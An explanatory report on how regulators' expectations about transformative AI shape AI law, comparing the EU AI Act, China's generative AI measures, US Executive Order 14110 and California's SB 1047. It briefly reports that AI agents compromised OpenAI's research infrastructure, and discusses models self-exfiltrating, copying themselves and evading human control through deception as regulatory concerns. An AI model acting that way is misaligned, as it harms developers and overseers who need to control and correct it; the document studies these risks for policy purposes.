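# How regulators' disbelief in near-term transformative AI shapes the rules they write

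## What AI developers expect, and what it means to regulate AI as ordinary technology

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, expect to build systems within a few years that could cause such a change. Most of the people who have written AI laws since 2021 in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain held the ordinary-technology view. They expected AI to be important but to spread over decades, as electricity did, and thought governments could handle it much as they had handled earlier technologies. Nobody can yet prove either forecast, but lawmakers still have to decide how to word their rules, and their decisions depend partly on what they expect.

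Several terms in this debate overlap. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) refers to what a system can do and, on one common definition, means a single system that can perform every economically valuable task. *Superintelligence* usually means a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. A company could in principle build an AGI that had no transformative effect for twenty years because hardly anyone used it. Much of the disagreement is about whether that could really happen.

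*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Developers call it *recursive self-improvement* if the systems design and build their own successors without human help. Automated research matters to forecasts because better models do more of the research, which then produces better models sooner.

### What the developers forecast

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in a report of 6 September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This would be a system that can advance AI research, including safety research, under human supervision. OpenAI also said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher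 a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, counted only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also gives success rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that some of the rise could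 come from better delegation, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Staff the company interviewed also complained about the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor.

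Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its forecast on the length of the software tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a person would need. According to its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. It has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven previously. If the trend holds, AI systems could manage tasks in 2027 that would take a person several weeks. Anthropic thinks the trend could stall but probably won't. It sets no date for recursive self-improvement, but *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance at 60% by 2028.

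Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index by which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI points out that some of the ratings behind the index come from Claude. Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that developers must slow down. In the second part of the essay, published in November, he proposed principles for legislation.

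Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, which would put it between 2028 and 2030. A few months earlier, he had said ten years. The January estimate is now nearly two years old and predates most of the progress that OpenAI and Anthropic cite.

There are reasons to discount these claims. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and describing a $30 trillion market, while its chief executive warned about the power of its products. Karpf also asks why anyone should let the industry police itself. A call to slow down is convenient for a company that is ahead. Some of the evidence, however, comes from outside the companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, conducted an assessment inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving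 on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. But it ran no controlled experiment, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Legislators therefore have to take much of the central claim on trust.

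### The ordinary-technology view

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They offer the thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

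Their prediction is based on a process with four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn the method into products. People and firms decide to use the products. Finally, use spreads through society, and organisations and laws change to fit. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in methods can leave the economy largely unchanged. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because the gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their factories around it.

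AI has met similar obstacles. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent predictions were cases doctors already suspected. Such errors make hospitals and courts slow to adopt complex models, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution is healthy. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, because a car cannot safely learn by trial and error on the road. Even when AI is available, people may use it only a little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it.

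The other half of the thesis distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on what an AI system can do in the world lie outside the system, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many opportunities to intervene. Because of these external limits, they do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually conceived. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of ordinary jobs. They therefore advise governments chiefly to build resilience.

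AI research is an awkward case for the argument that adoption is slow, because the people who invent the tool inside a frontier developer also use it, and they don't need approval from an outside institution such as a hospital. Adoption at OpenAI took months. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its human researchers worked; by mid-August they ran for three times as many. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that faster invention does not shorten the later steps between invention and widespread use. That answer is strong for most of the economy, but weaker for a danger that can arise without customers adopting the technology.

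### How the forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the AI forecasts of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, one would arrive between March 2028 and early 2031. This calculation is crude, but even the later date falls within the working life of a law passed today.

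Some of the misses were large. Todd, more bullish than most, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

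Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI research automates itself during 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that some forecasters expected scores near 90% on one standard coding test in 2025, but the models ended the year well below that. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as correct the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus's prediction that no system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

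Most of these scores measure capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on capability. There is less evidence on how fast AI is spreading, and it is mixed. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Yet Todd finds no large effect on economic output or employment so far, as most forecasters expected and the ordinary-technology view predicts. The past two years are evidence against the belief that AI would improve slowly, but it is still unclear how fast society will change as a result.

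### Three kinds of disbelief

People who doubt the developers often do so for different reasons. Some may think the predicted capabilities will not arrive soon. Others may expect them soon but think they will spread slowly. Still others may find the whole forecast plausible but think lawmakers should wait for proof.

Doubt about capability is the easiest kind to test, and events have undermined it the most. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A lawmaker whose only doubt is about capability ought to change course after seeing what the newest models can do.

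Such news does much less to change doubts about how quickly AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that a breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their view, just as a disappointing model should not persuade more people of it. Changing the mind of a lawmaker who agrees with them would take evidence from workplaces and hospitals, or evidence that AI can do serious harm before it reaches those places.

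Dean Ball's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) shows how someone can expect transformative AI and still oppose a law written for it. Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, guesses that such systems will first appear between 2029 and 2035. But Ball demands more confidence for a public rule than for a personal belief, because a rule burdens millions of people and is hard to undo. Ball therefore opposed a Californian bill on frontier models in 2024. Then OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and Ball concluded that the danger had become credible. A year later Ball supported the bill's successor. One reader objected that delay is risky too, because the politics of AI may be too bitter to pass a wise policy by the time everyone knows what it is.

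All of these doubts can produce the same cautious text. They part company over what would justify changing it.

### Five drafting choices

Legislators seldom state their forecasts in a statute, but a reader can infer something about them from five choices that a drafter has to make. The table shows invented clauses from an AI safety law, with one version for a drafter who expects AI to be an ordinary technology and another for one who expects transformative AI.

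| Choice | Expecting ordinary technology | Expecting transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "This Act applies to an AI system that its maker intends for use in hiring, lending or medicine." | "This Act applies to any AI model that a company trains with more than 10²⁷ operations, whatever its purpose." |
| Moment the duty begins | "The maker shall test the system before selling it." | "The developer shall test the model before its own staff use it for research." |
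| Who must act | "An employer that uses the system shall have a person review each decision." | "The developer shall keep the means to stop every running copy of the model." |
| Timetable | "These duties apply from three years after this Act passes." | "These duties apply from 60 days after this Act passes." |
| How the rule can change | "Only Parliament may amend the list of uses in section 1." | "The regulator shall review the threshold in section 1 every six months and may change it by order." |

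A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a model, company or use under it. Intended purpose is a good trigger if harm comes from particular uses. But a general model has no particular use, so such a rule doesn't cover it until someone builds it into a product. The alternative in the table is a compute threshold, which applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Compute only roughly indicates capability, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

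Whether a law covers internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, depends on when the law's duties begin. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its latest models. Because it had not yet released those models, a duty to test before sale would not have applied to them. A drafter who believes that a model poses risks only once customers use it would not consider this a gap in the law.

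Under the ordinary-technology view, the hospital or employer using an AI system is the one that should act, because it knows the setting and can overrule a bad decision. Someone worried about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, will look to the developer, because no employer can halt copies of a model running elsewhere.

If the length of task that AI can handle kept doubling every four months, as Anthropic reports, it would double nine times in the three years between the slower law's passage and its taking effect, a 512-fold increase. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the increase would be about 35-fold. During the faster law's 60 days, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.4 at the four-month rate. A three-year wait is reasonable to a drafter who expects none of this to matter outside the laboratory for a decade or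 two.

The procedure for changing a rule is the least reliable clue to what its drafter expects of AI. People who expect rapid progress tend to want a regulator who can update thresholds, but so might Ball, who worries about locking in a mistake and says the compute thresholds in the 2024 Californian bill were out of date before the governor vetoed it. A drafter who fears transformative AI may instead prefer a threshold that only the legislature can change, so that a friendly regulator cannot quietly raise it. The other choices may not reflect expectations about AI either, since a drafter may have copied an old product law or lacked the legal power to do anything else.

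## 2021 to 2024: The EU writes a product safety law and adds a chapter on large models

The European Union's AI Act began as a product safety law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers, which amend and pass EU laws, then spent much of three years deciding what to do about large models, which the Commission had left out. They kept the product law and added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Any provisions that might work on transformative AI are mostly in that chapter.

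### The 2021 proposal

The draft had 85 articles and nine annexes, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) aimed to address the risks of specific uses of AI, which it sorted into four levels. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and requiring openness about others, so that people would know they were talking to a chatbot. It left most uses alone. The bulk of the text dealt with the remaining level, high risk.

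An AI system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a medical device. Otherwise it was high-risk if its *intended purpose* appeared on a list of uses under eight headings, including education, employment, essential services and policing. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the company that develops the system and puts its name on it) describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. For example, a program was high-risk if its provider sold it for sorting CVs.

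Before selling the program, that maker would have to assess its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, make the program keep logs and design it so a person could oversee it. The maker would then check the program against these requirements, usually without an outside inspector, and attach the CE mark that also appears on toys and kettles. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes even the finished Act as essentially product safety legislation.

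The Commission's case for the draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), calls AI "a fast evolving family of technologies". The draft let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list, but only under the eight existing headings. The Commission could easily have added a new way of screening job applicants, but a system that was dangerous for reasons unrelated to hiring, policing or the other headings would have needed a new law. So the drafters expected rapid change in how people used AI, but much less in the nature of the technology.

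### A model with no intended purpose

OpenAI had already released such a system, the language model GPT-3, in June 2020. Customers used it to write advertisements and computer code and to answer questions. It had no intended purpose in the draft's sense, so the high-risk rules did not cover it.

If a bank had built GPT-3 into a tool for assessing loan applicants, the bank would have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to document training data it had never seen and correct faults in a model it could not alter. OpenAI could have done both, but it would have had no obligations to the authorities.

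The Council first confirmed the gap. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, wrote a compromise text stating that selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the law. A year later the governments had changed their minds. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they adopted a position under which general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had worked out how.

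The Parliament, which voted on its version on 14 June 2023, had more time to react. Its version put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", large models that are trained on broad data and then adapted by other companies. Whatever product the model ended up in, its developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test and register the model, and summarise the copyrighted material used to train it.

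France, Germany and Italy objected, and in a joint paper of November 2023 they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules. They argued that the risk lay in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself, so the EU should regulate applications, as the Commission had originally proposed. They also did not want to impose untested rules on companies trying to catch up with American rivals. Two of those companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied against the Parliament's version. Executives from more than 150 European businesses had already complained in an open letter that this version would damage Europe's competitiveness. The Parliament's negotiators replied, in effect, that if developers had no binding duties, the burden would fall on smaller companies that could not carry it.

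The claim that risk lies in applications applies the ordinary-technology view to the drafting of law. It is hard to know how much that view influenced the three governments, though. Whatever they expected of AI, they could have used the claim to resist costs for national champions such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament got binding duties on developers, with heavier ones for the most capable models. The reluctant governments got lighter duties for other developers, exemptions for open-source models and an option for developers to show compliance by following a code of practice they had helped to write. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March 2024, the Council gave its approval on 21 May and the law was published on 12 July.

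### Articles 51 and 52: which models carry systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. A model qualifies mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. In late 2023 the Commission thought that OpenAI's GPT-4, and probably Google's Gemini, were above this threshold.

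The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough formula for large language models:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

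Meta released the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model eleven days after the EU published the Act. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. To stay under it with a model of this size, Meta would have had to stop training after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
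|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small unnamed model in the Commission's guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 0.75% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Hypothetical mid-sized model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. A training run on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, crosses the threshold in about 23 days. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% either way.

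The compute threshold is the part of the Act least like ordinary product law, because it does not depend on a model's intended purpose and can require a provider to give notice of a model it has not yet built. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies book computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, and to give notice then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A regulator could therefore know about a dangerous model months before it exists.

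Deciding which compute to count is harder. Developers must include fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data they later discard. When they distil a "parent" model by training a smaller one to imitate it, they may leave out the compute that went into the parent. A distilled model could thus stay below 10²⁵ while inheriting much of what its parent could do. Developers may also leave out exploratory research if it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This exclusion makes sense when people do the research, but at a company where AI agents do it, the lessons are no longer learnt only by humans, and on a literal reading the agents' experiments might count towards the next model's total. Probably no one at the Commission meant this.

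Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, a rule that the Commission makes itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or Council objects. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the European Commission, the criteria include tests of the model's capabilities, the number of its users and its access to tools. Designation is the obvious remedy for a strong distilled model, but it depends on somebody noticing the model.

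A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, since a model that needs safeguards still has the underlying risk. The provider is more likely to succeed with evidence that its model is well behind the leading models.

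The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day. If those improve quickly, a model that met the definition in 2025 may no longer meet it in 2027, although it can still do everything it could before. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly justifies a changing list by "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". It is reasonable to expect society to adapt to spam or fake videos. But the danger from a model that can help build a biological weapon depends on whether defences have improved, and the release of a better model does not improve them.

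### Articles 53 to 55: what developers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It exempts open-source developers from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The bank in the earlier example now gets the information it needs. This is a sensible fix to the supply chain, and it would be worth having even if AI never advanced again.

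Article 55, for models with systemic risk, has four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
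- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The word "development" in the second duty extends it to risks that arise before a sale. The guidelines go further and treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, with risk assessment continuing from then on. Yet the recital on testing, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they cannot override an article.

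Another recital, the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lists risks a provider might look for, and here the Act goes far beyond product safety. The list includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves" or "training other models". The Act therefore describes loss of control and something close to automated AI research, even though France, Germany and Italy had wanted to confine it to applications.

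The recital presents these as risks that "international approaches have so far identified", and much of its wording matches the declaration of an AI safety summit in Britain and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, both from the autumn of 2023. Negotiators in a hurry copied a list that their own governments had already signed, so its inclusion doesn't show that EU lawmakers had accepted the developers' forecasts. The list also includes control alongside bias and discrimination without indicating which deserves more attention. The Act left the details to a code of practice, which appeared in 2025.

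The binding definition of systemic risk is also more commercial than the recital. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society, and it must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A value chain runs from the developer, through the companies that build on its model, to the public. A flaw in a popular model would spread this way, but a model that copied itself out of its developer's computers would not need customers to spread it. A court could stretch the definition to cover such a model, and the European Commission has already stretched the duty to report incidents. Its guidelines count as serious incidents both the theft of a model's parameters and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model takes its own parameters out.

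### Powers, fines and dates

The Commission can demand information under Article 91 and test a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it "may request" that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article says "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

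Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that uses AI for a banned purpose can be fined up to 7% of turnover. The higher fine for banned uses makes sense if the worst dangers come from how people choose to use AI rather than from the most capable models.

Recall is another product remedy. Customers can send back a recalled car seat, and a provider that hosts its own model can switch off access to it. But once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, it has no practical way to retrieve the copies. Article 93 also does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run or stop a company using a model on its own premises, although a lawyer might argue that the power to request mitigation covers these actions.

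The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans applied from February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to enforce these duties, so more than five years passed between its proposal and the first day it could fine a frontier developer. The high-risk rules, the core of the 2021 draft, take effect after the newer chapter on general-purpose models. They were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027 until an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

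### Models that stay inside the company

Frontier developers normally use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines at length whether the Act covers this period and calls it an open question. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

Product law traditionally treats a company's unreleased prototypes as its own affair, and two exemptions in Article 2 follow this tradition. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's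 *Recital 25*.

Neither exemption obviously fits a general model that a company uses to improve its successor. Article 2(8) should stop applying once the company starts using the model, because using a finished model to do research is different from doing research on an unfinished one. The word "sole" narrows Article 2(6), because a company that also uses the model for its accounts, or plans to sell it, has more than one purpose. Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either.

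Pistillo looks for a definition of scientific research in the EU's chemicals law, which gives special treatment to research done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The law puts research to develop a product or improve a production process in a separate category. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific, and using AI to make training more efficient would be product-oriented. The analogy helps classify research by its purpose but is weak on scale, since particle physicists at CERN do pure science with some of the largest machines in the world. A new training method that begins as pure science may also go into the next commercial model.

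A more basic difficulty is that, for general-purpose *models*, Article 2 of the Act mentions only placing on the market. The Act applies to AI *systems* that a provider either places on the market or puts into service, which includes supplying a system for its own use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

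Recital 97 can bridge the gap. A model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market. A model that does research needs access to code, tools and computers, so its developer will almost certainly have built it into a system. If internal use counts as putting that system into service, the duties that apply to the model begin. Pistillo adds that under any other reading, the Act would perversely cover a company's internal use of weaker, specialised AI but not of its strongest models.

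But the recital then exempts models from these duties when developers use them for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for harm. The European Commission reads this as overriding the exemption, so a developer whose model has systemic risk cannot rely on internal use. The recital's next sentence, however, excludes models that companies use only for research, development and prototyping before release.

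The word "always" is strong, and it suggests that the drafters had more than ordinary consumer products in mind. But it appears in a recital, while the limit to models on the market appears in an article, which carries more legal weight. The Commission's reading is probably the better one for a model that its developer will eventually sell in Europe, because Article 55 itself mentions development and the sale gives the Commission leverage over the company. The reading is much less secure for a model that the developer never releases. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers or judges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

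The gap is wider for developers outside the EU, and most frontier developers are American. The relevant definitions refer to use "in the Union" or "on the Union market". The Act arguably applies if an American company's staff in Paris use an unreleased research agent, and it may also apply if only the agent's output reaches them. If the company keeps both the agent and its output in California, the Act may not apply even on a generous reading of recital 97. The Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal from the European market would not help either, because the model would not be on that market.

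## 2022 to 2024: First rules in China, the United States and Britain

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered a powerful model that a Californian company uses in California and never sells, a case the EU's Act may miss. The governor vetoed the bill a month later. By then China had rules in force for chatbots and other AI services open to the public, and a presidential order had required American developers to report their largest training runs. The British government had decided against an AI law for the time being but had founded an institute to test new models. The table compares these texts by the five drafting choices.

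| Choice | China's generative AI measures (2023) | US executive order (2023) | California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Britain's white paper and institute (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a generative AI service to the mainland public | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or owning a very large computing cluster | Training above 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | The setting in which an organisation uses AI; for model tests, the developer's consent |
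| Moment the duty begins | Mostly at public launch, though some duties concern training data | When a company plans to train | Before training starts | When an organisation uses AI; tests come before release |
| Who must act | The company providing the service | The developer and the cluster's owner | The developer and the cloud company | Existing regulators, each in its own field |
| Timetable | 36 days after adoption | Reporting rules within 90 days | Audits and main penalties from January 2026 | No date |
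| How the rule can change | Agencies issue new rules and standards | The Commerce Secretary resets the thresholds | A state agency resets the compute thresholds every year | The government revises its policy |

### China: rules for what the public sees

China wrote its rules one technology at a time. A 2022 regulation covered recommendation algorithms, which decide what appears next in a news or video app, and required companies to file details of some of these algorithms with the authorities. Another, in force from 2023, covered "deep synthesis", AI that creates or alters images, video and other media, and set rules for labelling the results. In July 2023, seven central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which refer to both regulations and took effect on 15 August.

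A company that wants to launch a chatbot in mainland China must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect the rules on personal information and check the work of the people who label its data. If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 regulation. The phrase has no numerical test. It presumably covers a chatbot that will discuss politics with anyone, but not a tool for reading X-rays.

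Once the chatbot is running, the company is responsible for its output as if the company had written it. The output must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion, promote ethnic hatred or spread false information. A company that finds illegal content must stop the model generating it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend the service, and they can use "technical measures" against services from abroad. This is a blunter power to stop a service than the EU gave the Commission.

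In February 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity, SAC/TC260, added detail with its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which include a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain behind a model. A government that relied on foreign chips would want such a check whatever it expected of AI.

The 2023 measures do not apply to a company, university or other body that develops and uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Han Kun Law (2023), a Chinese law firm, reads this as exempting research and internal applications. The exemption is wider than the EU's and much clearer. A Chinese developer could train the most capable model in the world and use it to develop its successor, and the developer would have no duties under the measures until the public got access.

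The speed of the measures suggests that Beijing thought chatbots might soon influence a great many people. Regulators saw the danger in what people would read, so the measures left out anything a model might do without an audience. The agencies' existing jobs may explain this focus as well as any forecast does. China's internet regulator already policed online content, and the measures extended that work to a new source of it. Chinese guidance on loss of control came later.

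### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 dealt with the model itself. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Much of the order concerns familiar problems such as fraud, discrimination and job losses. But the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) also defines a "dual-use foundation model", a broad model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological and similar weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Biden therefore included loss of control in the definition that determined who had to report, while the EU mentioned it only in a recital. A model met the definition even if its developer had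 added safeguards against misuse of its dangerous abilities.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to. The companies had to tell the government about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how securely;
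- the results of red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing.

Until the government wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report whatever tests they had run on their models relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and "self-replication or propagation".

The reporting duty provisionally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 was well above the EU threshold but well below the American one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the American threshold was only 10²³, evidently because the drafters thought that a small, specialised model could also be dangerous.

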